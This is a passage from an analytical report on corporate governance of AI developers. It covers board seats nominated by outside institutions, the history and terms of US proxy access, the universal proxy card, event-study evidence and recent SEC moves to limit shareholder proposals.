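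She cannot report back freely either, because board papers are confidential. Delaware judges have sometimes allowed a director to share information with the large investor that put the director on the board. A union without shares could not count on the same permission. The Oversight Board's code also requires members to keep its cases, its deliberations and information about their colleagues confidential.

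An institution that nominates a director usually cannot remove them, because that power belongs to shareholders. A developer could solve this by making the institution a shareholder. For example, it could issue a university one share whose only right is to elect one director, much as Anthropic did for its trust. The university could then usually remove that director too.

Even without that power, a university can refuse to renominate a director, so a director who wants another term may be careful not to upset it. A long, non-renewable term would leave her freer to disagree with the university.

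The Sanders bill would change directors' duties. According to American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, the fund's directors would have to pursue the commission's goals even when this hurt the company financially, and shareholders could not hold them liable for doing so. Other directors who went along with them would have the same protection. The bill would make clear whom the fund's directors served, but the forum warns that other directors might give in to them for fear of government retaliation.

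### Objections to seats for outside groups

A board of delegates could start to bargain instead of deliberating. For example, a union's director might offer support on a safety question in return for a vote against layoffs. However, investors already send directors to boards, and those directors also have their own interests. This concern is more serious when outside groups hold most of the seats, because there may then be nobody who feels responsible for the whole company.

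The American Action Forum also warns that if one government body sends directors with the same goals to every AI company, rival companies may start to coordinate. The Sanders bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate how companies compete, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. Having different institutions nominate directors at different companies would reduce the problem.

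Some candidates may also know too little to be useful. The Corporate Governance Institute's *Boards of AI companies* predicts that members of the public would disrupt a board of executives and experts, and that other directors might find them a nuisance before seeing any benefit. Publishing the required qualifications and offering some training would help. But the company should not do the screening, because it could use the qualifications to keep out its critics.

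Companies also worry about leaks, especially of technical secrets. Outside directors have the same duty of confidentiality as other directors, and a serious breach can be grounds for removal. But strict secrecy may prevent a director who sees something dangerous from warning the institution that nominated her. The company could agree in advance on a few things she may report, such as that the board overruled a safety objection, without technical details.

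The hardest problem is keeping the nominating institution independent. Universities take research money and computing power from AI companies, and a safety institute may need a company's permission to test its models, so a company that cannot choose a director can still pressure those who do. Officials are also open to pressure, which is presumably why the Sanders bill limits each party to four commissioners. Spreading the seats among unrelated institutions and limiting what they accept from the company would help, but few institutions both understand advanced AI and have no ties to the companies building it.

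### Three outside seats out of nine

Suppose a developer has nine directors. A university, a union and a safety institute each fill one seat, and shareholders elect the other six from management's list.

Under the usual majority rule, a decision takes five votes if all nine directors attend. The three outsiders cannot delay a release or dismiss the chief executive by themselves, and they cannot stop the other six from meeting without them, because five are enough for a quorum. But if the outsiders vote together, they need only two allies, so management needs five of its six directors to defeat them.

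Suppose each director from management's list has a 30% chance of supporting a costly delay, independently of the others. If all nine directors come from that list, a majority supports the delay about 10% of the time. If three of the nine are outsiders who always support it, the figure rises to 58%. This is probably too optimistic, because directors chosen by the same people are likely to think alike. If the directors from management's list always vote together, the delay passes 30% of the time with or without the outsiders.

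The outsiders will sometimes disagree. If the company plans to replace its customer service staff with an AI system, the union's director may object, while the university's director sees no problem and the safety institute's director asks only how well the company has tested the system.

Directors nominated by an outside institution have some powers that don't depend on winning votes. They can question executives, ask for a dissent to be recorded in the minutes, and inspect company records for purposes related to the job. They can also resign publicly, but the institution then has no one on the board until it names a replacement.

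Management could bypass the outsiders by giving a committee of its own directors the power to approve releases. The charter could prevent this by guaranteeing the outsiders a place on that committee. It could also give them a joint veto by requiring seven votes from the full board to release a model that has failed a safety test. The other six directors would then be one vote short, even if the union had left its seat empty.

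## Proxy access: how shareholders nominate on the company's ballot

Someone who owns a single share of a US company can usually nominate a director, but winning votes for that person is expensive. The company uses its own money to send its candidates' names to every shareholder, so even shareholders who dislike those candidates help fund their campaign. A shareholder with a rival candidate traditionally had to run a proxy contest, which meant filing separate voting materials, sending them out and persuading people to return a different proxy card.

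The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told regulators that recent contests for board seats had cost $4 million to $14 million at larger companies and $800,000 to $3 million at smaller ones, according to a federal court opinion by Ginsburg (2011) in *Bus. Roundtable v. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n*. The Chamber was predicting what boards would spend to defeat outside candidates, and challengers have to compete with that spending. Boards use the company's money, while challengers recover theirs only if they win, according to Faegre Drinker's *SEC Proxy Access Rule Vacated by DC Circuit Court*.

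Proxy access removes much of this cost, because the company lists the candidate on its own proxy card and prints a supporting statement, usually of up to 500 words. Campaigning is optional for the nominators.

### Attempts at a federal rule

In 2003 the SEC proposed, but never adopted, a cautious version of proxy access. Shareholders who had held more than 5% of a company for two years could have nominated one to three directors, but only after some sign of discontent, such as shareholders withholding more than 35% of the votes from one of the board's candidates.

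Three years later a federal appeals court ruled that the insurer AIG could not keep a shareholder's proposal for proxy access off its ballot. In response, the SEC proposed two contradictory rules in 2007. One would have let holders of more than 5% of a company's shares propose access bylaws. The other, which the SEC adopted, let companies leave such proposals off the ballot.

The financial crisis of 2008 made boards look less deserving of protection. In 2009 the SEC proposed access for shareholders who had held their stock for a year, with an ownership threshold of 1% at the largest companies and 5% at the smallest. Rule 14a-11, which it adopted in August 2010 by three votes to two, required a shareholder or group to have held 3% of the votes for three years at companies of any size. They could nominate up to a quarter of the board, or one person if a quarter came to less than one. Anyone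 seeking control of the company was ineligible.

The SEC's *Facilitating Shareholder Director Nominations* (2010) presented the rule as a way for shareholders to use the rights they already had under state law to nominate and elect directors. Companies could not opt out (Mintz Levin, 2010). The rule exempted only companies where state law or the company's own charter or bylaws barred shareholders from nominating directors.

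The rule never took effect. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the Chamber of Commerce sued in September 2010, and the SEC suspended the rule while the case went on. In July 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington struck it down.

### What the court objected to

The law requires the SEC to consider how a new rule will affect efficiency, competition and companies' ability to raise money. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the court, found that the SEC had not done so properly.

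The SEC had suggested that boards might save money by not fighting outside candidates. Ginsburg called this speculation. A committee of the American Bar Association had said that a board that thought its own candidate was better would have a duty to oppose the outsider. The SEC had not estimated what such fights would cost, although figures from past proxy contests were available.

The court also found the evidence of benefits weak. The SEC had relied on two studies that the court thought unpersuasive, and had dismissed others that reached the opposite conclusion. It was also inconsistent about how often shareholders would use the rule. It cited predictions of frequent use when it described the savings to shareholders, but assumed rare use when it described the costs to companies. The SEC never estimated how many of the new nominations would replace proxy contests that would have happened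 anyway.

Business groups also feared that pension funds run by unions and governments would threaten to nominate directors to win something unrelated to the share price, such as better benefits for union members. The SEC thought that requiring a 3% stake held for three years would screen out most such investors, but the court said the SEC had avoided the question.

A pension fund that nominated an AI safety researcher would probably face the same accusation, because delaying a risky product can lower the developer's share price. A fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies could reasonably answer that an AI accident at one of them could damage the rest, which can give it a purely financial reason to want more caution than the developer's other shareholders do.

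The ruling was narrower than its tone suggests. The court did not decide whether proxy access was a good idea, whether the SEC should have let each company's shareholders choose, or whether the rule violated companies' freedom of speech by making them pay to distribute views they opposed. The SEC could have tried again with a better economic analysis, but it announced in September 2011 that it would not seek further review, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates*. It did not propose a replacement.

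### How access spread company by company

One part of the 2010 reform survived, an SEC amendment to Rule 14a-8 that let shareholders again propose access bylaws. Rule 14a-8 makes companies put certain shareholder proposals on their ballots. Access now depended on private ordering, in which each company adopted its own rules instead of following a regulator's rule.

Only 15 US companies had adopted proxy access before 2015. Then public pension funds, led by New York City's, began campaigning for access at the threshold the SEC had chosen, ownership of 3% of the shares for three years. In 2015 shareholders voted on 91 proposals to adopt access and passed 55. Many other companies agreed before a vote, and the New York funds withdrew most of their proposals after negotiating. Among the large US companies in the S&P 500 index, the share offering access rose from under 1% in 2014 to 76% at the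 end of 2019. These figures come from *Proxy Access*, a review by Gregory, Grapsas and Holland, lawyers at Sidley Austin. Only 6% of the smaller companies in the Russell 2000 index offered access.

The New York funds' proposals were not binding, so a board could ignore the result. Netflix adopted proxy access only after proposals had won majorities at four annual meetings. *The Latest on Proxy Access* (Gregory, Grapsas and Holland) describes a company whose board refused to adopt it after votes of 75% and 77% in favour. At another company, where the chief executive controlled 84% of the voting stock, the proposal never got more than 9%. Proxy access therefore spread mainly to large companies where scattered investors could embarrass or vote out the board, and few of today's AI developers fit that description.

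This route may close, because in September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing that it had never had the authority to make such a rule. Mondaq's *The SEC’s Rule 14a-8 And Proxy Proposals* (2026) notes that the rule stays in force until the SEC makes a final decision. Abolishing it would not cancel existing access bylaws, but boards can often amend their own bylaws. If a board then weakened its access bylaw, shareholders would no longer have the cheapest way to ask for it back.

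### The four main terms

Proxy access bylaws are very similar across companies. Gregory and colleagues compared the bylaws of 644 companies that had adopted proxy access since the start of 2015. The usual bylaw lets shareholders who have held at least 3% of the shares for three years nominate up to 20% of the board. Up to 20 shareholders can combine their shares to reach 3%.

All but six of the companies set the ownership threshold at 3%. Without a threshold, someone with a few hundred dollars of stock could make the company put a candidate with almost no support on its ballot, at other shareholders' expense. But 3% of a larger company takes more money to buy. A safety charity with $5 million to invest could reach the threshold at a small company but would fall far short at Microsoft.

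The holding period is meant to keep out investors who buy shares, push for a quick sale or a large payout, and leave. It also excludes an investor who bought two years ago and intends to stay for 20. Nominators must normally keep their shares until the annual meeting, and about a third of the bylaws also require them to state whether they intend to keep them afterwards, typically for a year. That requirement discourages investors who would want to sell if the company rejected their candidate.

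The nominee cap prevents a group from taking over the board through a cheap procedure designed for minority representation. Three-quarters of the companies allow two candidates or 20% of the board, whichever is greater. The guarantee of two matters because companies round down, so 20% of a nine-member board, or 1.8 seats, would allow only one nominee. Apple's bylaw had no such guarantee, and a 2019 proposal to add one got 29% of the vote. Investors who believe the whole board has failed can use proxy access to replace only about a fifth of it.

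Limiting groups to 20 holders spares the company from checking the ownership records of hundreds of people, and it ensures that each member has a substantial stake. Funds run by the same manager usually count as one holder. The limit excludes broad coalitions, such as 300 small foundations and church funds that care about how a company tests its AI systems. Companies reply that a few big institutions own so much stock that 20 holders are enough. In 2017 dozens of companies persuaded the SEC's staff of this with data about their own shareholders.

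### The smaller conditions

A bylaw also has to say what counts as owning a share. Large funds often lend shares for a fee to traders who are betting that the price will fall, and the borrower has the vote while a share is on loan. Nearly all the bylaws count loaned shares on certain conditions, usually that the owner can recall them within three or five business days. Always counting them would let a fund nominate with votes it had given away, while never counting them would disqualify many pension funds because of a routine way of earning extra income.

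Shares don't count if the holder has used other contracts to pass on the risk of owning them. Otherwise someone could hold 3% of a company, bet a larger sum against it, and nominate a director who would harm it. This condition can also disqualify a long-term investor who has insured part of a large holding against a fall in price.

Nominators must also declare that they don't intend to change or influence control of the company. This keeps out investors who want to take the company over, but it can also exclude other critics. In 2016, funds linked to the investor Mario Gabelli tried to nominate one director at National Fuel Gas. The company rejected the candidate, pointing out that the funds had earlier pressed it to spin off some of its assets and had made regulatory filings that investors use when they may seek influence, and the funds gave up. An investor that had publicly urged an AI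 developer to sell its military business might also have its candidate rejected, even if it wanted only one seat out of ten.

Some funds pay their nominees a bonus if the share price rises, which gives a director a reason to favour quick gains. Most bylaws address this by requiring candidates to disclose any outside pay connected with their candidacy or service. But 11% of bylaws disqualify anyone who receives such pay, even if they disclose it. A researcher could be disqualified under these bylaws if her institute kept paying part of her salary while she served on the board. Disclosure seems the better rule, because it lets shareholders judge whether the money is a problem.

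At 71% of the companies, a candidate who gets too few votes is temporarily barred from standing again. The bar usually lasts two years and applies to anyone who gets less than 25% of the vote. It spares the company from having to circulate the same candidate every year when she has little support. However, unfamiliar ideas often gain support slowly, and a candidate who gets 15% one year might have got 30% the next. If insiders hold more than three-quarters of the votes and oppose a candidate, she will get less than 25% even if every other shareholder supports her.

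If shareholders nominate more candidates than the cap allows, the company gives priority to the nominators with the largest holdings. Suppose that two places on the ballot are open and three groups, with 6%, 4% and 3% of the shares, each submit a ranked list. The first choices of the 6% and 4% groups get the places. This fixed order stops management from picking the outsiders it likes best, but it favours the largest investors, who may have business with the company. A candidate usually still counts toward the cap after her nominator withdraws her, so a large shareholder on good terms with management could in principle use up a place by nominating someone and then withdrawing her.

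At most of the companies, an outsider who wins a seat also counts toward the cap for the next two or three years, so that outsiders cannot take over the board a fifth at a time. If two outsiders already sit on a board of ten, nobody else can use access until that period ends. At 77% of the companies, the board can also drop access candidates if any shareholder, or in some versions only the one who nominated them, starts an ordinary proxy contest. This avoids a confusing three-way election, but under the broader version the board could drop a pension fund's safety candidate because a hedge fund started a contest over dividends.

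Many proxy access bylaws exclude nominees who have been an officer or director of a competitor in the past three years. The rule is meant to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. In AI, where senior people often move between a handful of companies, it would rule out some of the few outsiders who have helped run a developer of advanced systems. Researchers who were never officers or directors would still be eligible.

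The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, objects to several of these terms, including the limit on group size and the bar on unsuccessful candidates. But between 2017 and 2019, shareholders voted on 72 proposals to loosen existing access bylaws and passed none, with average support below 30%. Gregory and colleagues infer that most investors are satisfied, though investors who never expect to nominate anyone would vote the same way.

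### A company worth $1 trillion

Suppose that a developer is worth $1 trillion and has ten directors. Under the usual terms, shareholders would need to hold 3 percent of its shares, worth $30 billion, to nominate two directors. A group of 20 holders, the largest allowed, would need an average of $1.5 billion each.

Few investors who might want to act own $1.5 billion of one company. If the developer makes up 1.5% of the US stock market by value, a fund that tracks the market would need $100 billion in US shares to own that much of it. Only the largest public pension funds are that big, and the group needs 20 such holders. Even if one member brought $10 billion, the other 19 would need more than $1 billion each on average. A few of the biggest fund managers could reach 3% alone, but they have their own reasons for not acting.

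At a company worth $2 billion, each member of a group of 20 would need to hold only $3 million in stock. Under the SEC's 2009 proposal, which set a 1% threshold for large companies, the trillion-dollar developer's shareholders would have needed $10 billion, or $500 million each for a group of 20. That is still a large holding, but many more funds could hold that much.

The ownership threshold is harder to reach and to stay above at fast-growing companies. AI developers may issue new shares to raise the enormous sums they need for computing power. If a company increases its number of shares by a tenth, a group that owned 3.2% of the company will own only 2.9%, and must buy more shares or lose its right to nominate.

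### What three years means for a newly listed developer

Under the usual terms, someone who bought Anthropic shares on the day they were listed, 19 November 2026, could not nominate a director until 19 November 2029.

The timetable for nominations can add to the wait. Most companies accept access candidates only between 150 and 120 days before the anniversary of their last proxy statement. If Anthropic issued its statement each year in mid-April, it would accept names from mid-November to mid-December. Someone who bought shares on the first day of trading would be able to nominate just before the window closed in 2029, and shareholders would vote on the candidate in the spring of 2030. Someone who bought a month or more later would miss that window and have to wait until 2031 for a vote.

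A safeguard that starts three and a half years after a listing may come too late for the most important decisions, because AI systems have changed enormously in less time than that. Until then, only people who owned shares before the listing could qualify, and the wording of the bylaw would determine whether their earlier ownership counted. Most of them would be founders, employees and early investors. These shareholders are the least likely to be independent of management, because a private company largely chooses its own investors.

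A company could require one year of ownership for the first year or two after its listing, and three years of ownership after that. This would let some short-term investors nominate directors, but the 3% threshold and the cap on seats would still limit their influence.

### Access at companies that build AI

Microsoft adopted a proxy access bylaw on the usual terms in 2015, and Amazon did so soon afterwards. At Meta and at Google's parent, Alphabet, the founders hold about half the votes or more, so a candidate nominated by other shareholders would have little chance without the founders' support, regardless of the bylaws.

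SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it merged with Elon Musk's company xAI. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its public share sale, describes rules requiring all shareholders except Musk to give the company advance notice and certain information before nominating directors.

SpaceX also uses a Texas law to restrict shareholder proposals other than nominations, including proposals for an access bylaw. Proposers must have held $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares for six months, and they must seek support from the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Many investors could meet the $1 million threshold, but seeking that support costs money, and Musk, who has most of the votes, can defeat the proposal.

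At Anthropic, where the trust and the founders dominate board elections, the number of seats that outsiders could compete for matters more than the usual 20% cap. Reuters reports that once most of the founders have left and their special stock has ended, the board will split into three groups of directors with staggered terms. Ordinary shareholders could then have more influence, but only two or three of the seven seats would be up for election in any year. A few companies with staggered boards limit proxy access candidates to half of the seats up for election, which at Anthropic would allow one candidate a year.

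At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters said investors expected, 3% of Anthropic would cost $45 billion.

### The universal proxy card

In 2021 the SEC adopted a different reform, Rule 14a-19, which requires each side in a contested election to list both sides' candidates on its proxy card. The rule has applied since the end of August 2022. Before then, a shareholder voting by mail generally had to choose one side's card and could not easily vote for, say, eight of management's candidates and two of the challenger's.

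A challenger needs no minimum stake or holding period and can contest every seat, but it must file its own proxy statement and send materials to the holders of at least 67% of the votes. The holders don't have to agree or reply. The requirement stops someone from getting names onto the company's card without running a campaign.

| | Rule 14a-11 (never in force) | Usual access bylaw | Universal proxy card |
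|---|---|---|---|
| Stake needed | 3% of the votes | 3% of the shares | No minimum |
| Holding period | Three years | Three years | None |
| Seats open to outsiders | 25% of the board, at least one | 20% of the board, usually at least two | Every seat up for election |
| Nominator who wants control | Ineligible | Ineligible | Eligible |
| Who sends out the materials | The company | The company | Each side sends its own |
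| Where it applies | Most listed companies | Companies that adopted it | Most listed companies |

The cost of the 67% requirement depends on who owns the company. If a few hundred institutions hold most of the votes, a challenger can reach them cheaply, especially since the rules allow a short notice with a link to materials online. Reaching millions of small investors costs more. If founders hold 50.1% of the votes, all other shareholders together hold only 49.9%, so the challenger must also write to the founders it may be trying to outvote in order to reach 67%.

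For a small investor who wants to nominate an independent director at a very large developer, the universal proxy card is much more realistic than proxy access. Paying lawyers and running a campaign might cost millions of dollars, but proxy access would require holding $30 billion of stock. Proxy access suits a large, patient shareholder who wants one or two seats and prefers to avoid a public fight. Few shareholders fit that description, and those who do can often meet with the chairman instead.

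The card has also changed how challenges end. According to EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026), companies and activist investors, who buy shares to press for changes, increasingly settle because mixed voting makes results hard to predict. In the first quarter of 2026, activists won 41 of their 45 board seats through settlements. Settlements get outsiders onto boards faster, but the activist and the company agree on the names in private, and other shareholders never get a contested vote. Settling also mainly helps shareholders who can make a credible threat, which is easier for a hedge fund with a large stake than for a safety charity with a hundred shares.

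### One rule, company choice or standard terms

When the SEC wrote the 2010 rule, it rejected letting each company's board or shareholders decide whether to have access, arguing that this approach alone would not help shareholders as effectively. Later history partly supports this argument. Campaigning company by company took years to bring access to most large companies, and boards could still refuse after losing a vote. A voluntary system is also least likely to reach the companies whose managers are hardest to remove, although a compulsory right to nominate would achieve little where those managers have most of the votes.

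Supporters of company choice reasonably reply that if access exists for the shareholders' benefit, it is odd to forbid them to turn it down. Shareholders of one company might reasonably think that outside candidates would distract the board, while those of another might want a threshold lower than 3%. Letting each company set its own rules also allows experiments, and a general rule might fit AI developers badly because their boards are unusual. For example, a rule giving shareholders up to a quarter of Anthropic's seats would have to specify whether the trust's seats counted.

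In practice, though, companies have experimented little. Of the access bylaws that companies adopted in 2019, 82% had the same four main terms. Companies copied the SEC's abandoned 3% threshold because investors would accept it and their lawyers could tell them it was normal. Gregory and colleagues advise companies to be ready to justify any departure from the standard. Standard terms are convenient for funds that own shares in thousands of companies and don't want to study thousands of bylaws. But a company worth $1 trillion ends up using the same percentage as one worth $1 billion, though nobody has shown that 3% suits both.

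One compromise is a standard set of access terms that applies unless a company's shareholders vote to change it. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued for something like this in 2010. They said that even people who favour letting each company choose should accept access as the default, because a board can organise a vote against access more easily than scattered investors can organise one in favour. But if founders hold most of the votes at an AI developer, they could opt out on the first day. Requiring a majority of the other shareholders to approve the opt-out would prevent that.

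The SEC is now moving in the other direction, with a 2026 proposal that would leave shareholder proposals mainly to state law and each company's own rules. The agency argues that the federal rule has held back both, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026). Its main legal claim is that Rule 14a-8 is beyond its powers. A&O Shearman, which advises companies, calls this "startling", because it would presumably mean the rule has been invalid for decades. The firm expects lawsuits if the SEC goes ahead. States could adopt access rules of their own, but Texas has so far used its freedom to let companies make it harder for shareholders to bring proposals.

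People who own no shares cannot use any of these arrangements. Even a generous federal rule would protect the public from a reckless AI developer only if a large investor had its own reasons to want a more cautious board.

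## What proxy access has done in practice

Most large US companies have adopted proxy access, but their shareholders have almost never used it. According to Gregory and colleagues, 71% of S&P 500 companies had an access bylaw at the end of 2018 and 76% had one a year later. The most recent count, in EY's *Corporate Governance by the Numbers* (2025), was 72% in June 2025. These counts come from different databases, so the lower figure is not good evidence that companies have dropped their bylaws. Adoption has probably levelled off. EY also found access bylaws at 84% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, but at only 25% of mid-sized companies and 12% of small ones. McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026), a set of talking points for people lobbying Congress, gives a total of about 800 companies.

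### Two attempts to use it

Shareholders who nominate through an access bylaw must file a Schedule 14N form with the SEC, so each attempt leaves a public record. Gregory and colleagues found only two attempts through the end of 2019.

In November 2016, the Gabelli funds tried to use proxy access to nominate a director at National Fuel Gas. The company rejected their candidate two weeks later, and the candidate withdrew five days after that. Because the funds gave up, no court decided whether an investor that has pressed a company to spin off a business can later use proxy access there.

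The other attempt succeeded, but nobody opposed it. Steven Colmar co-founded The Joint Corp., a chain of chiropractic clinics, and left its board in 2017 after disagreeing with its strategy and doubting that management could carry it out. In June 2018 Colmar's proposal for an access bylaw won 96% of the vote; the board took no position. The company adopted an access bylaw on the usual terms that August. In December a trust that Colmar managed, which held about 3.8% of the shares, nominated Glenn Krevlin, a hedge fund founder. The board and ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, both recommended Krevlin, who won more than 99% of the vote in May 2019.

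Colmar was a co-founder, a former director and the brother of the company's corporate secretary, so he was much better placed than most shareholders. The board was willing to recommend Krevlin, so it could have nominated him itself. The case shows that the procedure works, but it gives little evidence about whether shareholders can use access to elect a director the board opposes.

No one appears to have made a third attempt since then. Bandera Partners, a later investor in The Joint Corp., got a director onto the board by negotiating. Its *Amendment No. 3 to the Schedule 13D* (2023), which reports a 26.7% stake, describes an agreement under which the company would appoint Jefferson Gramm to its board in January 2024 and include him among its own nominees at the next annual meeting.

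### How event studies work

Because there have been so few nominations to examine, researchers have mostly studied share prices. An event study uses how prices move when news comes out to estimate what investors think of it.

The researcher works out how a company's shares usually move with the market. Suppose they usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If both rise 1% on the day of the news, the shares have done 0.2 percentage points worse than expected, and this difference is called the abnormal return. One company's abnormal return could have many causes, but averaging over hundreds of companies removes much of the effect of causes unrelated to the news.

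A rule that covers nearly every listed company is harder to study, because news about it can move the whole market and therefore the benchmark. Researchers therefore compare companies the rule would affect a lot with companies it would affect little. They also need the news to be a surprise, since prices already reflect what investors expect, and to come on a day without other important news.

### Studies that found gains

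*Does Shareholder Proxy Access Improve Firm Value?* (2013), by Bo Becker, Daniel Bergstresser and Guhan Subramanian, examines how share prices reacted when the SEC unexpectedly announced on 4 October 2010 that it was suspending its access rule. Companies with more institutional shareholders, especially activist ones, lost value that day compared with other companies, and the losses came just after the announcement. The pattern was similar on the day in July 2011 when the court struck the rule down. Shareholders at these companies were the most likely to use access, so the relative losses suggest that investors had valued it.

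Jonathan Cohn, Stuart Gillan and Jay Hartzell examined several events around the 2010 rule in *On Enhancing Shareholder Control* (2016). Share prices rose when shareholders seemed likely to gain power and fell when they seemed likely to lose it. The effect was stronger at companies that were performing badly, companies with shareholders likely to act, and companies where a large stake was relatively cheap to buy. It was weaker at companies whose shareholders might have aims other than a higher share price.

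The best evidence on access bylaws, as opposed to the federal rule, comes from the New York City pension funds' campaign. In November 2014 the funds announced proposals for proxy access at 75 companies. Tara Bhandari, Peter Iliev and Jonathan Kalodimos found that these companies' shares gained an average of about 0.53% on the news, a result McRitchie cites as the work of SEC staff. For a company worth $20 billion, that is $106 million. The researchers also found that the funds had not concentrated on the companies likely to benefit most, which is a point in favour of a general rule.

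Investors also learned from the announcement that some large pension funds were unhappy with these 75 companies and intended to press them. Part of the gain may reflect that attention, so a company that adopted the same bylaw quietly might see a smaller gain.

### Studies that found losses

*Shareholders in the Boardroom* (2012), by Ali Akyol, Wei Fen Lim and Patrick Verwijmeren, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that share prices tended to fall when SEC rules making it easier for shareholders to nominate directors became more likely, and to rise when they became less likely.

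David Larcker, Gaizka Ormazabal and Daniel Taylor studied a wider set of proposed rules on executive pay and governance in *The Market Reaction to Corporate Governance Regulation* (2011). Share prices reacted worse at companies that had many large shareholders, or where small institutions could easily have combined to nominate a director. They argued that regulators would disturb arrangements that companies and shareholders had already chosen because they suited both.

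Thomas Stratmann and J.W. Verret studied small companies in *Does Shareholder Proxy Access Damage Share Value in Small Publicly Traded Companies?* (2012). Congress had told the SEC that it could exempt small companies from the proxy access rule, and many investors expected it to. In August 2010 the SEC instead gave companies worth less than $75 million a three-year delay. Stratmann and Verret found that this surprise lowered the value of small companies.

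### Why the results conflict

Some of these results are compatible. A $1 million contest costs a $50 million company 2% of its value but a $10 billion company only 0.01%, so access could easily harm small companies and help large ones. Access could also lower share prices on average while raising them at badly run companies.

The findings of Larcker's group and Becker's group are harder to reconcile. Both groups expected proxy access to matter most at companies where large or institutional investors held a lot of the stock. Larcker's group found that these companies lost value when access became more likely, while Becker's found that they lost value when it became less likely.

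The difference in terms may be part of the reason. Larcker and colleagues studied news from before the SEC settled on a 3% stake held for three years. Its 2009 proposal would have given access to shareholders with as little as 1% held for one year, which pension funds with political aims could have used more easily. Investors could reasonably dislike that version and still like the stricter one that the SEC suspended in 2010. The earlier news also came during a financial crisis and was mixed with proposals about pay, while the suspension concerned access alone. The evidence from October 2010 therefore seems somewhat stronger, though it relies heavily on price movements over one or two days.

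All of these studies measure what access is worth to shareholders. If a director nominated by outsiders persuaded an AI developer to delay a profitable but dangerous system, the share price might fall, and the nomination would look like a failure in an event study.

### Whether an unused right matters

The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock predicted in *The Insignificance of Proxy Access* (2011) that access would change very little, and thought that both reformers' hopes and business groups' fears were exaggerated. Access saves a nominator the cost of printing and mailing a separate proxy card, but a candidate the board opposes still needs lawyers and a campaign. Hedge funds will pay for campaigns, but they seldom hold shares for three years and often want more seats than access allows. The mutual funds and pension funds that could qualify seldom want to nominate anyone.

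The record since then fits their prediction well. If hundreds of companies have had proxy access for most of a decade and shareholders have tried to use it twice, there has been about one attempt per few thousand annual elections.

Supporters of access reply that a right can work without anyone using it. A board that expects to lose a contest may give a shareholder what it wants beforehand, and a count of nominations would miss that effect. Suppose a pension fund asks an AI developer to add a safety expert to its board. The directors would find agreeing mildly annoying, but a public defeat 20 times worse. If they are sure the fund would win, they should agree whenever they think the chance of it nominating someone is more than 5%.

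Across all companies, the chance of a nomination in any year is far below 5%. The relevant chance for this board is that of a particular fund making a nomination after the board has refused it, which could be much higher. A fund that cannot assemble 3% of the shares cannot make such a nomination, and the board can probably tell from public filings whether a fund could reach that threshold.

New York City's comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds, claimed in 2019 that proxy access had made boards more responsive. According to Gregory and colleagues, he credited it with pushing 62 companies to nominate 77 new directors who were women or people of colour. Shareholders had used the right only once, so that would be a large effect. However, he was describing the results of his own campaign, and his office and other big investors were also pressing companies about diversity at the time,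 so many of these companies might have chosen the same directors without an access bylaw.

The 0.53% gain in share prices is better evidence that access affects bargaining, because it came before anyone had used an access bylaw. But if investors were reacting to the pension funds' attention, the gain would also be consistent with Kahan and Rock's view of access.

A more decisive test would be to study shareholders who own more than 3% of a company and are publicly unhappy with it. Under the usual proxy access terms, they cannot nominate anyone until they have held the shares for three years. If the threat of a nomination matters, boards should become more willing to meet their demands shortly before or after the third anniversary, while companies without an access bylaw should show no such change. If Kahan and Rock are right, the anniversary should make no difference in either group. The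 test would separate the effect of the right to nominate from the effect of having an unhappy large shareholder, who is present both before and after the anniversary.

Researchers can also compare companies where a governance proposal narrowly passed with companies where one narrowly failed, since these should be similar in most other ways. McRitchie cites work by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who found that passing a governance proposal was associated with an abnormal return of 1.3%. For proxy access, researchers could check whether companies where a proposal narrowly passed later appointed more directors suggested by shareholders. This is difficult because the votes do not bind boards. Some companies adopt access after a proposal fails, and of the four where one passed in 2019, only two had adopted access by the time Gregory and colleagues wrote.

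### Have universal proxy cards replaced access?

Shareholders tried to use proxy access only twice in the seven years before September 2022, while hundreds of companies were adopting it. The universal proxy card, introduced that month, gives shareholders an alternative that requires no minimum stake, but it came too late to explain most of the disuse of access.

The card hasn't led to a large increase in contests either. Sidley's *How Three Years of the Universal Proxy Card Rules Have Changed Proxy Contests* (2025) counts 45 contests that got far enough for a major advisory firm to recommend how to vote between January 2018 and the card's introduction, and 31 in the three years after it, or about ten a year in both periods. A broader count, which includes contests that ended earlier, gives 72 in the card's first year, which Sidley describes as generally in line with previous levels. More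 recently, *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026) reports a sharp fall in activist campaigns.

What has changed is how many seats challengers win when shareholders vote.

| Contests that reached a vote | Before the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 31 | 25 |
| Challengers won at least one seat | 39% | 48% |
| Challengers won exactly one seat | 10% | 24% |
| Challengers won at least half the seats they sought | 39% | 24% |
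| Average seats won per contest | 1.1 | 0.9 |

These figures are from Sidley, which advises companies facing such campaigns. With only 25 votes since the card came in, one or two different results would change the percentages noticeably. Even with the card, activists can fail. According to Barclays' *2024 Review of Shareholder Activism* (2025), they won seats in three of the ten US proxy fights in 2024, and got six of the 38 seats they sought.

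Still, the card seems to have made it easier to win a single seat, which is roughly what access was meant to do. A shareholder who wants to put one safety expert on a developer's board, and who can pay for a campaign, now has less reason to wait three years to qualify for access. The card may therefore keep access from becoming popular, though it cannot have displaced much use so far.

### New limits on shareholder proposals

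Since late 2025 the SEC has been making it harder for shareholders to propose access bylaws under Rule 14a-8.

Until November 2025, a company that wanted to leave out a proposal usually asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, which said the staff would not recommend action against the company. Both sides generally treated the answer as final. That month the SEC stopped examining these requests. If a company stated that it had a valid reason for leaving a proposal out, the staff would send a letter saying they did not object, which A&O Shearman likens to a rubber stamp. In August 2026 the staff announced that they would stop sending even those letters, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026).

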